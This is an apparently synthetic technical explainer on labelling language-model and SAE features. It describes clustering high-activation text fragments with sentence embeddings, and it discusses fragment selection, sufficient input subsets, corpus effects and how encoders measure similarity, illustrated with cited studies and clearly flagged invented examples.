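# Clustering text fragments with sentence embeddings to label what model features respond to

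## What is being explained, and the steps of the method

Clustering text fragments with sentence embeddings is a method for describing what a part of a language model responds to. A researcher collects pieces of text that strongly activate the part, uses a second model to turn each piece into a list of numbers, groups the pieces whose numbers are similar, and names each group. The names together form the description. The method also works on the decisions of a classifier, a program that sorts texts or images into classes.

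### Features, and why people want names for them

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, it computes thousands of quantities, layer by layer, to predict the next token. A feature is one of these quantities, and its activation is the value it takes on a particular token or text. Terminology varies in the field. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) lists "neuron", "feature", "expert" and "unit" as names for the same thing. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) reserves "neuron" for an intermediate value in the layers that process each token separately, and counts a neuron as firing when its activation is positive.

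Training sets a model's weights without anyone choosing what each feature responds to, so researchers have to find out afterwards. Features are often polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated kinds of text, such as chess openings and soup recipes. Feldhus and Kopf attribute this to superposition, in which a model represents a vast number of concepts as combinations of neurons, so any one neuron takes part in many of them.

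The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a few active units out of many. It takes the vector of activations $x$ at one token, computes from it a much longer vector $z$, and rebuilds an approximation $\hat{x}$ from $z$. In one common version, training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second term is the summed size of the units' values times a weight $\lambda$, and it penalises having many units on at once. This assumes, as *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) explains, that a whole dataset spans many concepts while a single sentence contains very few. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) expand 4,096 numbers into 65,536 units and leave 128 of them active on average. Each unit is also a feature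 that needs a description. Researchers hope that SAE units will be easier to describe than neurons, though Feldhus and Kopf do not regard polysemanticity as solved.

People label features so that they can use them. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) mentions safety assessments, bias detection and model editing. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) adds steering, in which an engineer turns a feature up to change what the model writes. All of these uses require knowing what the features represent, but there are too many features to label by reading examples by hand. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses 3.9 million SAE features from only six models.

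### From a corpus to a tested label

The method has five steps, which Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, run in this order:

1. Choose texts and tokens. The input is one feature and a corpus. The researcher runs the explained model over the corpus, records the feature's activations and keeps the places where they are high. The output is a set of fragments, which may be token subsets, phrases or longer excerpts.
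2. Embed the fragments. A sentence encoder, a model trained to give texts of similar meaning similar vectors, turns each fragment into one vector, its embedding. The usual measure of how alike two embeddings are is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them.
3. Cluster the vectors. An algorithm puts fragments together when their vectors lie close. The output is a set of clusters and, with some algorithms, a remainder that belongs to none.
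4. Name the clusters. A person or a language model reads the fragments of one cluster and writes a label, or a program picks the most typical fragment. The label names a concept, a property of text that people can recognise.
5. Test the names. The researcher finds or generates new texts that match the label, sets them beside control texts chosen without regard to it, and runs the explained model on both. The output is a score. A common one is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen matching text activates the feature more than a randomly chosen control text; 0.5 is chance.

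The method uses the explained model only to choose the fragments in the first step and to run the test in the last. In between, the encoder, the clustering algorithm and the labeller process only text and vectors, so they add no information about the model. They would group and label fragments from any source, even a random one, and the result might look just as orderly.

### A feature inside a model, or a classifier's decision

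The method explains a function that takes a text and returns a number. For a feature, the number is its activation. For a classifier, it can be the predicted probability of one class, and the classifier assigns that class when the probability passes a threshold.

In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) explained the decisions of networks that predicted ratings from beer reviews. They cut each review down to a sufficient input subset, a minimal set of words from which alone the network still predicted a good aroma, and clustered these sets across many reviews. One cluster held combinations of "grapefruit", "mango" and "pineapple", "creme brulee" recurred in another, and a third held general praise such as "amazing" and "wonderful". They based the distance between two sets on how many words they shared, without using a sentence encoder.

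*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a related method that does use embeddings, applied to an image classifier that decides entirely from text. The method finds candidate phrases by attribution, which calculates how much each word contributed to the decision, then masks the phrases to check their importance. It clusters the phrases within each class and picks one phrase to represent each cluster. The embeddings come from the classifier's own encoder, so similarity between phrases is measured in the embedding space of the model being explained.

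Carter and colleagues know from the selection step that their words are enough for the classifier's decision, because they ran the network on those words alone. A high activation gives no such assurance, because a feature can fire strongly on a text without changing anything the model does next. Even with a classifier, the evidence covers only the selected words, not the label a reader gives their cluster. A reader would call the first beer cluster "tropical fruit", but the cluster does not show whether "papaya" would lead the network to the same decision.

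### An invented example: the word "back"

Suppose an SAE feature fires on every occurrence of the word "back" and on nothing else. From a corpus of shopping reviews, health forums and memoirs, the selection step picks six fragments: "money back", "cash back", "lower back", "sore back", "back in 1990" and "back in March". A sentence encoder embeds them by meaning, the clustering algorithm groups them into three pairs, and a language model names the pairs "refunds", "the body" and "past dates". The method therefore labels the feature as polysemantic, with three concepts, even though a single rule explains all six fragments.

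Each step worked correctly. Every fragment contains "back", so the algorithm can't use that word to separate them and groups them by their other words: "money" and "cash", "lower" and "sore", "1990" and "March". The concepts also depend on the corpus. Rugby reports would have added a fourth concept, with fragments containing "full back".

Rereading the six fragments does not help, because all of them fit both accounts. It takes new text to tell the accounts apart:

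| New text | Prediction from the three labels | Prediction from the rule "back" |
|---|---|---|
| "I got my money back" | fires | fires |
| "They refunded my ticket" | fires | silent |
| "My knee hurts" | fires | silent |
| "She came back late" | silent | fires |

The fragments and clusters do not establish the single-word rule, either. A different feature, which fires on "back" in text about refunds, bodies and dates but not in "she came back late", could produce exactly the same fragments and clusters. The three labels would be partly right for that feature.

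Some features are tied to one word. Cho and colleagues call them single-token features, meaning that one vocabulary item and its variants dominate the activation. The number of such features depends on the criteria. Among 294,912 SAE features of GPT-2 small, an old and small model, 364 met their final criteria and 7,171 met their loosest ones. (They report these as 1.48% and 29.2% because they divide a count over all twelve layers by the width of a single layer.) The number also depends on the detection method. In one family of SAEs for Llama models, a method based on activations found almost no single-token features, while one that compares the features' directions with the model's word vectors found 2,872.

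Even in this simplest case, labels can leave out a feature's top word. Cho and colleagues checked the 364 features against the automatic explanations on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features, and found the top word in only 64% of them. The other 36% are not all errors, since a paraphrase may still be correct, but a reader could not learn from their wording which word to test.

More features depend on a handful of words than on a single word. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) reports that, among the features ranked highest as candidates for "reasoning", between 30% and 78% got more than half of their total activation from their 30 strongest tokens. The percentage varied with the model, layer and dataset. Because these features were a selected group, the result does not carry over to SAE features in general.

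Wang and colleagues randomly sampled 1,000 features from an ordinary SAE. For each feature, they checked whether at least six of ten strongly activating contexts shared a stable meaning or function that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could explain. Only 17.2% passed. The other 82.8% are not all like the invented "back" feature, because some follow no recognisable rule. Wang and colleagues also found a real feature similar to the invented one, which fires on "wait" both where a text abandons one line of reasoning for another and where nobody is reasoning.

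### Three claims behind a label

Someone who labels a cluster "refunds" may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The most modest claim is that these fragments are alike. "Money back" and "cash back" both concern getting money returned, and anyone can check this without running the model being explained. Sajjad and colleagues loosely define a concept as a group of words that are coherent with respect to a linguistic property, and the pair meets that definition. But this only means that the sentence encoder has picked up a concept in English, which doesn't show what the model's feature responds to.

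Claiming that the feature fires on text of this kind is a bigger step. In Huang and colleagues' exact version of the claim, for every input in a test set, the activation is above zero if and only if the input belongs to the set of strings that the explanation picks out. The invented feature fails in both directions. It doesn't fire on "They refunded my ticket", which belongs to the set, and it fires on "she came back late", which doesn't. The standard needs adjusting when a feature has several labels, because the label "refunds" isn't expected to cover the dates as well. The feature should then fire only on text that matches at least one of the labels, but it should still fire on all the text that matches each label.

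For editing and steering, the most important claim is that the model uses this concept. Huang and colleagues distinguish information a neuron encodes from information the model uses, and they ask for an intervention to show that the model uses it. In their example, a neuron has the label "years". The model receives "The year after 2023 is", but the neuron's value is replaced with the one it takes on a prompt about a different year. If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to match.

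Gur-Arieh and colleagues show that a feature's effect can differ greatly from what it fires on. One feature fires mainly on sentences about competitive business and finance, but amplifying it promotes the concept of war, as in "trade war" and "bidding war". A label such as "business competition" might predict well when the feature fires without indicating this effect.

Interventions also need careful interpretation. If deleting the "back" feature changes what the model writes after "money back", the feature matters there. This does not show that the model uses it as a refund feature, since the same deletion might change the output just as much after "sore back".

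### Other ways of describing parts of a model

Feldhus and Kopf sort description methods by their target. Some targets are native parts of the model, such as neurons and attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens. Others are structures that researchers extract, such as SAE features and circuits, which are groups of parts that carry out a task together. Most neuron descriptions follow the method of Bills and colleagues at OpenAI, who in 2023 showed GPT-4 the texts that activated a neuron most and asked for an explanation. Clustering starts with the same kind of text but allows several descriptions per feature, which creates the risk of splitting "back" into three descriptions.

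Other methods do the grouping differently. *NeuronScope* (2026) has a language model write broad explanations, then breaks them into small components and groups those. *Circuit Insights* (2025) groups examples by circuit, so the grouping is based on the explained model's own computation. Gur-Arieh and colleagues can describe a feature without any activating texts, using the tokens that the feature makes more likely in the output.

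The survey excludes methods that explain final predictions, so it doesn't cover the work on classifiers. It groups evaluations of descriptions of internal parts into five families, which don't address the three claims equally. Predicting activations from a description and testing the feature on matching inputs both concern when a feature fires. Output-based tests concern what the model uses. Semantic similarity compares a description with a known concept or with other descriptions. Human raters most often see the strongest examples and judge whether the description is plausible. Raters who saw "money back" and "cash back" would have little reason to object to "refunds".

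## Selecting the texts and tokens that drive a feature or a decision

The invented "back" feature got three wrong labels partly because of the fragments that were clustered. A researcher determines those fragments by choosing which texts to keep and how much of each text to pass to the encoder.

### The highest activations, or a spread of them

The simplest rule is to sort a corpus by activation and keep the top ten or hundred texts. If the feature detects a single thing, these texts should show it most clearly. But they are an extreme sample, and a text can rank high for reasons that have little to do with the feature.

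In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a language model from 2018. They took 164,246 questions from the website Quora and listed the ten that most activated each of the 768 neurons in BERT's final layer. Only 4,551 different questions filled the 7,680 places in these lists. A single question about a Dr. Dre lyric made the top ten of 56 neurons, and the 1% of questions whose vectors lay farthest from the others filled 48% of the places. Someone labelling these neurons one at a time would repeatedly see the same odd questions.

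Lists of top-activating texts also work poorly for polysemantic features. Bolukbasi and colleagues give the example of a direction that combines ten concepts. Its top ten sentences might contain one for each concept, which would leave a clustering algorithm nothing to group. A longer list helps only if the concepts activate the feature about equally strongly. If a feature's activation reaches 9 on chess openings but only 6 on soup recipes, and the corpus contains plenty of chess, the top hundred texts will include no soup recipes.

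The alternative is to divide the activations into bands and sample from each one. The sample then includes the soup, and the researcher can also see whether a concept fades as the activation falls. To study such changes, Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each corpus by activation, cut it into five equal groups and counted 915 common words in each group. Within a single corpus, the word's count rose or fell steadily across the five groups for between 22.7% and 29.6% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. For example, "quick" became steadily rarer in the Quora questions as neuron 275's activation rose, which a list of top sentences could not show because the word is missing from them.

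Lower bands include texts on which the feature responds only weakly, perhaps by accident, and the clustering will group those too. For SAE features, the bands have to divide only the positive activations. A typical unit in the SAE of Wang and colleagues is at zero about 99.8% of the time, so if the bands covered the whole corpus, nearly every one would be full of zeros.

A researcher who samples only the texts with the strongest activations should claim only that the label fits strong activations. Huang and colleagues' strict test counts every activation above zero, so a label based on the top ten texts can easily fail it.

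### One neuron, several corpora

The choice of corpus matters at least as much as the range. Bolukbasi and colleagues noticed this with neuron 221 of BERT's final layer. The Quora questions that activated it most asked what a song means. The top Wikipedia sentences, taken from a question-answering dataset, began with a date and reported an event. The top sentences from online novels described a character taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Each corpus alone suggested a clear concept, so a researcher with only one of them would have had no reason to doubt it.

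To find out how common this is, they added a random sample of Wikipedia to the other three corpora, making four corpora with 624,712 sentences. BERT puts a special marker before each sentence, and they used the final-layer vector at that marker to summarize the sentence. Each of the vector's 768 numbers is one neuron's activation. For comparison, they also scored the sentences along random directions, which mix all 768 numbers with random weights.

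Two annotators then looked at ten sentences at a time and judged whether the sentences shared a pattern. The annotators knew the corpus, but not whether the ten were top sentences or random ones.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets judged | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Average number of sentences in a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.8 |
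| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.9 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.1 |

The average count across the four corpora was 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. The sample is small, with only five to eight neuron sets from each corpus. Even so, the top sentences for random directions looked as meaningful as those for real neurons, which is striking because nothing in BERT's training singled out those directions.

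Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three causes. The first is that the corpora occupy different regions of BERT's vector space, so the texts farthest along any direction look different in each corpus. A linear classifier could identify with high accuracy which corpus a vector came from.

They also point out that BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences at the far end of a direction are often neighbours and resemble each other whatever the direction stands for. To test this, they measured how closely the distances among a set's top sentences matched the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. On a scale from 0 to 1, sets with a pattern averaged 0.026 and sets without one averaged 0.010. The difference is unlikely to be chance, but both numbers are too small to give much support to the paper's conclusion that the patterns come "primarily" from such neighbourhoods.

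The third cause is that the six annotators differed in how readily they identified patterns, finding from 0.56 to 1.6 per direction. The effect remained after Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the most distant 10% of sentences, so outliers like the Dr. Dre question do not explain it.

A feature can look polysemantic in a clustering analysis because the corpus is a mixture. If a researcher pools neuron 221's top ten sentences from each corpus, a sentence encoder will probably separate songs, dated events and small gestures, and the clusters will match the corpora. Merging the corpora before sorting doesn't solve the problem. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the top tens of two corpora, all ten sentences from one corpus had higher activations than all ten from the other in 62% of cases, so a merged list would come mostly from one source.

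Two easy checks help. The first is to record where each fragment came from and see whether the clusters group fragments by source. The second is to run the whole method on a random direction. If the resulting clusters are just as tidy, the tidiness of the original clusters is not evidence about the feature.

Still, 1.9% of neuron-word pairs rose or fell steadily in all four corpora, far more than chance would produce. The words that did so for the most neurons were mainly grammatical, such as "can", "is" and "are", which a reader would not pick out as a concept from ten top sentences.

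SAE features, unlike BERT's neurons, are inactive on most text, so the figure of 2.5 patterns shouldn't be applied to them. A narrow corpus limits the analysis of both, because it can't reveal a response to a concept that doesn't appear in it.

### Which tokens to keep

Most texts contain much more than the tokens that activate a feature. For example, the "back" feature fires only on the last word of "The airline cancelled our flight to Lisbon and it took months to get our money back". If the researcher embeds the whole sentence, the encoder will place it near other complaints about travel, and its cluster may be labelled "airline problems". The vector doesn't record that the feature did not fire on "airline", "flight" and "Lisbon". With enough excerpts like this, the clustering sorts the corpus by topic and gives almost no information about the feature.

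An activation threshold avoids this by keeping only the tokens where the feature's activation passes, say, half of its maximum in that text. For the invented feature, this correctly leaves the fragment "back" every time. But a feature's activation at one token also depends on the text before it. A feature might fire on the full stop at the end of every sentence about refunds, and the threshold would then leave only full stops.

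The usual compromise is a window of words around the token. In a model that processes text from left to right, the window should end at the token, since the words after it cannot have affected the activation.

Attribution scores estimate which words made a feature fire, while activations show where it fired. Occlusion removes a word and measures the change in the output. LIME removes words in many combinations and fits a simple linear model to the results. Integrated gradients moves step by step from a neutral input to the real one and adds up how sensitive the output is to each word along the way. A classifier with a single output per text has no per-token activations to threshold, so selecting fragments from its texts requires an attribution method.

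We must also decide where each fragment begins and ends. The crudest method is to take all n-grams, which are runs of *n* neighbouring words. A sentence of twenty words has 57 runs of one to three words, and many of them start or stop in the middle of a phrase. A parser, a program that divides a sentence into nested grammatical phrases, gives fewer and more readable candidates, but it can miss the right one. In "we got our money back", "our money" and "back" attach separately to "got". The parse tree therefore contains "our money", "back" and "got our money back", but not "money back".

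### Sufficient input subsets

All these methods score words first and leave it open whether the chosen words would be enough by themselves. Carter and colleagues make that the definition. Let $f(x)$ be a network's output on a text $x$, and let $\tau$ be the threshold above which it makes the decision. For a set of words $S$, let $x_S$ be the same text with every word outside $S$ masked. They look for sets $S_1,\dots,S_K$ that have no word positions in common and meet three criteria:

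1. $f(x_{S_k})\ge\tau$ for every set, so each one is enough for the decision.
2. No smaller set $S'\subset S_k$ has $f(x_{S'})\ge\tau$, so no set contains anything unnecessary.
3. $f(x_R)<\tau$, where $R$ is all the words outside the sets, so what remains is not enough.

A long review has too many possible subsets to check them all, so the search works backwards. A procedure called BackSelect masks one word at a time, each time choosing the word whose removal leaves the output highest, until every word is masked. A second procedure, FindSIS, then restores the words, starting with the last one masked, and stops as soon as the output reaches $\tau$. The restored words form one sufficient subset. The search sets them aside and repeats the process on the rest of the text.

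Here is an invented example with four words and a threshold of 0.50. With everything masked, the output is 0.20. "Amazing" adds 0.35. "Mango" or "pineapple" alone adds 0.10, but the two together add 0.40. "Watery" subtracts 0.05. The full text therefore scores 0.90, and the first backward pass goes as follows:

| Visible words | Word masked next | Output afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| amazing, mango, pineapple, watery | watery | 0.95 |
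| amazing, mango, pineapple | mango | 0.65 |
| amazing, pineapple | pineapple | 0.55 |
| amazing | amazing | 0.20 |

In the second row, masking "pineapple" would have worked equally well, while masking "amazing" would have left only 0.60. FindSIS restores "amazing", the output reaches 0.55, and {amazing} becomes the first subset. The other three words together still score 0.55, so the search continues. FindSIS masks "watery", then the two fruits. One fruit alone scores 0.30 and both together score 0.60, so the second subset is {mango, pineapple}. "Watery" alone scores 0.15, so the search ends.

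The example also shows a gap in the third criterion. If "watery" subtracted 0.15, the three words left after the first round would score 0.45, and the search would stop without reporting {mango, pineapple}, although that pair alone still scores 0.60. Words that count against a decision can therefore keep the search from finding words that support it. The second criterion is also only partly guaranteed. Carter and colleagues prove that no single word can be dropped from a subset, but dropping several at once might still leave enough to support the decision.

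The backward passes here took 10 and 6 runs of the model. For a text of $p$ words and $k$ subsets, the number of runs grows as $p^2k$, so a 200-word review takes about 20,000 runs for its first subset. Running the candidates for each step in parallel reduces the waiting time but not the computation.

That computation is feasible for one classifier and a few thousand reviews. The definition applies equally well to a feature, with the activation as $f$, but the computation would be hard to scale to millions of SAE features.

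In return, the fragments are short. For predictions of a good aroma, the median subset was 3.9% of the review. When Carter and colleagues instead ranked words by LIME or integrated gradients and added them until the prediction held, they needed 7.2% and 7.7%, and in the worst cases more than 80%. Given only the sentences that people had marked as being about aroma, the network often failed to reach its original prediction, so the passages readers consider relevant are a poor guide to the words a network needs.

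### Clusters from two networks

Carter and colleagues clustered the subsets with DBSCAN, an algorithm that needs only the distance between each pair of items. They used the Jaccard distance between word sets:

$$d(A,B)=1-\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The sets {grapefruit, mango, pineapple} and {mango, pineapple, incredible} share two of their four distinct words, so their distance is 0.5. Sets with no common word have a distance of 1, whatever their words mean.

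This choice affects the results. Three of the seven clusters for a good aroma contain general praise, with "amazing" and "wonderful" in one, "fantastic" in another and "awesome" in a third. A sentence encoder would probably have merged them. A shared-word distance would have put all six "back" fragments close together, whereas the encoder split them by meaning. Neither measure is right for every model, because the shared-word distance groups fragments by wording and the encoder groups them by meaning, and a feature or classifier may depend on either.

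The subsets came from an LSTM, a network that reads words in order and keeps a running memory. Carter and colleagues then trained a convolutional network (CNN), which scans windows of three words, on the same reviews. The two networks were almost equally accurate, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.74 between predicted and actual ratings. But words that were sufficient for one network were typically insufficient for the other.

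When they clustered both networks' subsets together, the clusters for "delicious", "wow" and "very nice" came entirely from the CNN, while 70% of a cluster around "complex aroma" came from the LSTM. They conclude that the CNN relies more on praise that could apply equally to taste or looks.

The percentages also depend on how many subsets each network contributed in total. Firmer evidence comes from the clusters that contain subsets from only one network, and from the failure of one network's subsets on the other. A cluster of words from beer reviews therefore reflects the particular network as well as the reviews.

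### Masked text and the model's training

One objection to this method is that the network's output on heavily masked reviews may not reflect how it handles ordinary ones. If the median subset is 3.9% of a review, the input is about 96% mask, and the network was not trained on such inputs.

Carter and colleagues replaced each masked word with the average of all word vectors. To justify this, they masked one random word in each of 10,000 trials and compared the result with substituting a random word from the corpus. On average, the prediction hardly changed with either replacement. Zero vectors, padding and deletion had larger effects. But a test with one masked word is weak evidence of what happens when nearly all the words in a review are masked.

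Later work offers only indirect evidence on this question. In *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) masked 15%, 40% or 80% of the input in tasks such as finding code that matches a query, and tried sufficient input subsets. With 80% masked, BERT kept more than 90% of its performance, although people could no longer make sense of the text. This suggests that a subset that looks meaningless may still carry a real statistical signal, so an odd cluster is not necessarily caused by the masking.

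However, Li and colleagues trained their models on the masked inputs, so their result doesn't show how a model behaves on such text without that training. A more direct check would be to insert "mango" and "pineapple" into ordinary, lukewarm reviews and see whether the predicted aroma rises.

### Phrases as fragments

Before sparse autoencoders, several groups used whole phrases as their fragments. In *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs*, Na, Choe and colleagues (2019) studied character-level convolutional networks for translation and classification. For each unit, they averaged the activation over all positions in a sentence and kept the ten training sentences with the highest average. This average favours short texts, because a single activation of 10 averages to 2 over five positions and 0.2 over fifty.

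They then parsed the ten sentences and took every word and phrase in the parse trees as a candidate, along with parts of words such as the plural "s". To test a candidate, they repeated it until it was as long as an average training sentence and ran the network on the result. The three candidates with the highest activation became the unit's concepts. For the invented "back" feature, they would have tested "money", "cash" and "back" separately, and only "back" would have made the feature fire.

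Na and colleagues chose repetition after other scores had failed. One of these, a measure of association with the top ten sentences, ranks phrases by the share of their occurrences that fall in those sentences. A long phrase that occurs only once, in a top sentence, therefore ranks above a word that occurs in all ten and in 990 others. Occlusion also favoured long phrases, since removing "hit the ball" removes "hit" as well.

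One translation unit got the concepts "legal", "law" and "legislative", and another got "what", "who" and "where", which share a grammatical role. The method can miss what the examples have in common. The legal unit's top sentences include one about safe animal feed, which contains none of the three concepts.

Na and colleagues checked the concepts by comparing activations on text with and without them. Text that repeats a concept gave by far the largest difference, as expected, because they had picked the concepts by their activation on repeated text. Such text, for example "law law law", is also as unlike a network's training data as a masked review is. Ordinary training sentences that contain a concept are a fairer test, and they also activated the units more than random sentences did, though by a smaller margin.

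*SELFEXPLAIN* (Rajagopal, Balachandran and colleagues, 2021) builds the selection into a text classifier by adding two layers. One scores each phrase in the input's parse tree by comparing the phrase's vector with that of the whole sentence. The other retrieves similar phrases from the training data. On a set of film reviews, accuracy rose from 93.4% to 94.6% with one base model and from 94.8% to 95.1% with another.

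Rajagopal and colleagues also trained a separate classifier on the explanations alone. It reached 84% accuracy with the input phrases, 93% with the retrieved phrases and 90% with the full reviews. The 93% shows that the retrieved phrases reveal the sentiment, but it doesn't show that they caused the prediction. They cannot have driven the decision as words in the input can, because they need not occur in the input. For one negative review, the layer retrieved "empty theatres" and "tumble weed", neither of which is in the text.

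The input phrases have better support, since removing the top one lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 14% in a sample of 50 reviews. But the choice of top phrases was unstable. In a sentence about a "charming and often affecting journey", dropping "very" before "charming" and adding "of people" at the end made "of people" one of the top phrases.

In *EDUCE* (Bouchacourt and Denoyer, 2019), the model learns which fragments to select. For each of ten concepts, it selects one excerpt of three to ten words from the text and classifies the concept as present or absent. The final prediction uses only these ten binary values. An extra training term rewards excerpts that a simple classifier can assign to the right concept from their averaged word vectors.

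This reduced accuracy somewhat. On news articles, the model reached 87.5%, compared with 92.1% for an LSTM that read the full text. The extra term made the groups much easier to tell apart. A classifier trained afterwards assigned 78% of excerpts to the right concept with the term and 31% without it. In beer reviews, one concept matched, with 97% precision, the passages that people had marked as describing appearance. But a concept from the news articles mixed excerpts about swimming, a music video and downloading.

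Bouchacourt and Denoyer trained the model to pick excerpts that form tidy groups, so the tidiness is weak evidence that it has found natural concepts. The groups are linked to the decision much more strongly than in most clustering, because the prediction depends only on the ten values. However, the model processes the whole text before it picks an excerpt, so the excerpt may not contain everything that influenced the choice.

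These three methods are obsolete as tools for today's language models. Na and colleagues used character-level networks, which differ greatly from the transformers that people now want to explain. SelfExplain and EDUCE need a classifier trained together with its explanations, so they cannot explain a model that already exists. PRISM takes a trained model as it is, while *Caption Bottleneck Models* still uses phrases as its fragments.

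## Turning fragments into vectors with a sentence encoder

The selection step leaves fragments such as "money back" or {mango, pineapple}, and a sentence encoder turns each one into a vector. Whether two fragments get nearby vectors depends on how the encoder was trained. A researcher can instead take the vectors from the model being explained.

### From token vectors to one vector

An encoder splits a text into tokens and looks up a starting vector for each. Its layers then adjust every vector using the others, so "back" after "money" ends up with a different vector from "back" after "lower". Pooling turns these token vectors into one. Some encoders average them, which is called mean pooling. Others add a special marker at the start or end of the text and keep only its vector, which draws on all the tokens.

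Cosine similarity compares two of the resulting embeddings, $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The numerator multiplies matching entries and adds up the products, and the denominator divides out the lengths, so only direction matters. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For $(3,4)$ and $(4,3)$ it is 24/25, or 0.96.

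Pooling by itself doesn't produce a good measure of meaning. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, compared cosine similarities with human ratings of how related two sentences were, across seven datasets:

| Source of the vectors | Average rank correlation with human ratings (×100) |
|---|---|
| BERT, start marker only | 29.19 |
| BERT, mean pooling | 54.81 |
| GloVe, averaged | 61.32 |
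| Sentence-BERT, base size | 74.89 |

GloVe is an older method that gives each word the same vector in every context. Averaging these vectors worked better than using pooled vectors from BERT, a far more capable model, because BERT had not been trained to make its pooled vectors comparable.

Reimers and Gurevych trained Sentence-BERT on a million sentence pairs, each labelled "contradiction", "entailment" or "neutral". They ran the same BERT on each sentence separately and adjusted it until a simple classifier could predict the label from the two embeddings and the difference between them. Ordinary BERT has to process every pair jointly, so finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences takes about 50 million runs, or 65 hours. Sentence-BERT processes each sentence only once and takes about five seconds, which makes it practical to cluster thousands of fragments.

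Current encoders keep this design but start from large language models. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3 Embedding*, use models that process text from left to right, and take the vector of a marker at the end. They train with a contrastive loss. In simplified form, for a text $q$, a matching text $d^+$ and some non-matching texts $d^-_k$, it is

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s(q,d^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(q,d^+)/\tau}+\sum_k e^{s(q,d^-_k)/\tau}}$$

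Here $s$ is cosine similarity and $\tau$ is a constant that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.1, the matching text has a similarity of 0.80, and there is one non-matching text. The loss is 0.13 if the non-matching text has a similarity of 0.60, and 0.47 if it has a similarity of 0.75. Training therefore does the most to lower the similarity of non-matching texts that score almost as high as the matching one.

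A language model wrote about 150 million training pairs for Qwen3 Embedding. *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) takes its loss function from Qwen3 Embedding.

### Why the training pairs matter so much

The encoder's training loss pulls together the vectors of whatever texts the training data pairs, without using a definition of meaning. The choice of pairs can be quite specific.

Reimers and Gurevych trained one version of Sentence-BERT on triplets from Wikipedia, each with two sentences from the same section of an article and a third from a different section. One triplet paired a sentence about a broadcaster joining the BBC in 1988 with one about media attention in 2012, and the third sentence was about her playing golf. The trained encoder correctly identified the sentences from the same section in 80% of new triplets, compared with 65% for averaged vectors. Training on paraphrases would do little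 to bring the first two sentences together, so the same fragments could form a "career" cluster with one encoder but not with the other.

Retraining an encoder can also separate texts whose vectors were close together. MPNet, a widely used sentence encoder, gave "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" a cosine similarity of 0.81. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) retrained it on 248,000 generated triplets in which a hedged version of a sentence (using "probably", for example) counted as similar and a negated version as dissimilar. After retraining, the similarity between the two global warming sentences fell to 0.39.

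Improving the encoder's grasp of negation lowered its score on general clustering tests from 43.69 to 36.88 out of 100.

 

Filtering the training data has a similar influence. For a second round of training, Zhang and colleagues kept about 12 million generated pairs whose cosine similarity was above 0.7. This filter probably drops pairs with less obvious connections, such as two sentences that share only a grammatical construction.

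### The "back" fragments under three measures

Word overlap, the measure Carter and colleagues used, gives every pair of the six invented "back" fragments a similarity above zero, because all six contain "back". "Money back" and "cash back" share one of three distinct words, so their similarity is 0.33, the same as for "money back" and "lower back". The two date fragments share "back" and "in", so their similarity is 0.50, and "money back" and "back in March" have a similarity of 0.25. "Money back" and "They refunded my ticket" share no words, so their similarity by this measure is zero.

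Averaged word vectors fall in between. Suppose all the word vectors have the same length, "money" and "cash" have a cosine similarity of 0.8, "money" and "lower" are at right angles, and "back" is at right angles to all three of those words. The average for "money back" then has a similarity of 0.90 with "cash back" and 0.50 with "lower back". The averages now reflect the difference in meaning, but all three fragments remain similar because the vector for "back" is the same in each and makes up half of the average.

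A sentence encoder gives "back" different vectors in "money back" and "lower back" because a word's vector depends on its neighbours. Shared words still strongly affect how similar the encoder rates two texts. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) built pairs of texts that differed in how many words they shared while the relation between their meanings stayed the same. All nine encoder set-ups he tested gave the pair with more shared words the higher similarity in at least 97.5% of comparisons.

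The single-word rule still fails, because a word that all six fragments contain can't separate them from one another. Adding fragments without "back" might make the six cluster together, because the shared word would then distinguish them from the added fragments.

The vectors probably still encode the word itself. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE on the embeddings of 3.8 million Wikipedia sentences. One of its units fires on Ajax the football club, Ajax the ship and Ajax the Greek hero. Others fire on the number 21 or on the phrase "There is". These are selected examples from one encoder, but they show that an embedding can record a word's form across unrelated meanings. Cosine similarity compares whole vectors, so a shared word form is only one of the things that affect the score.

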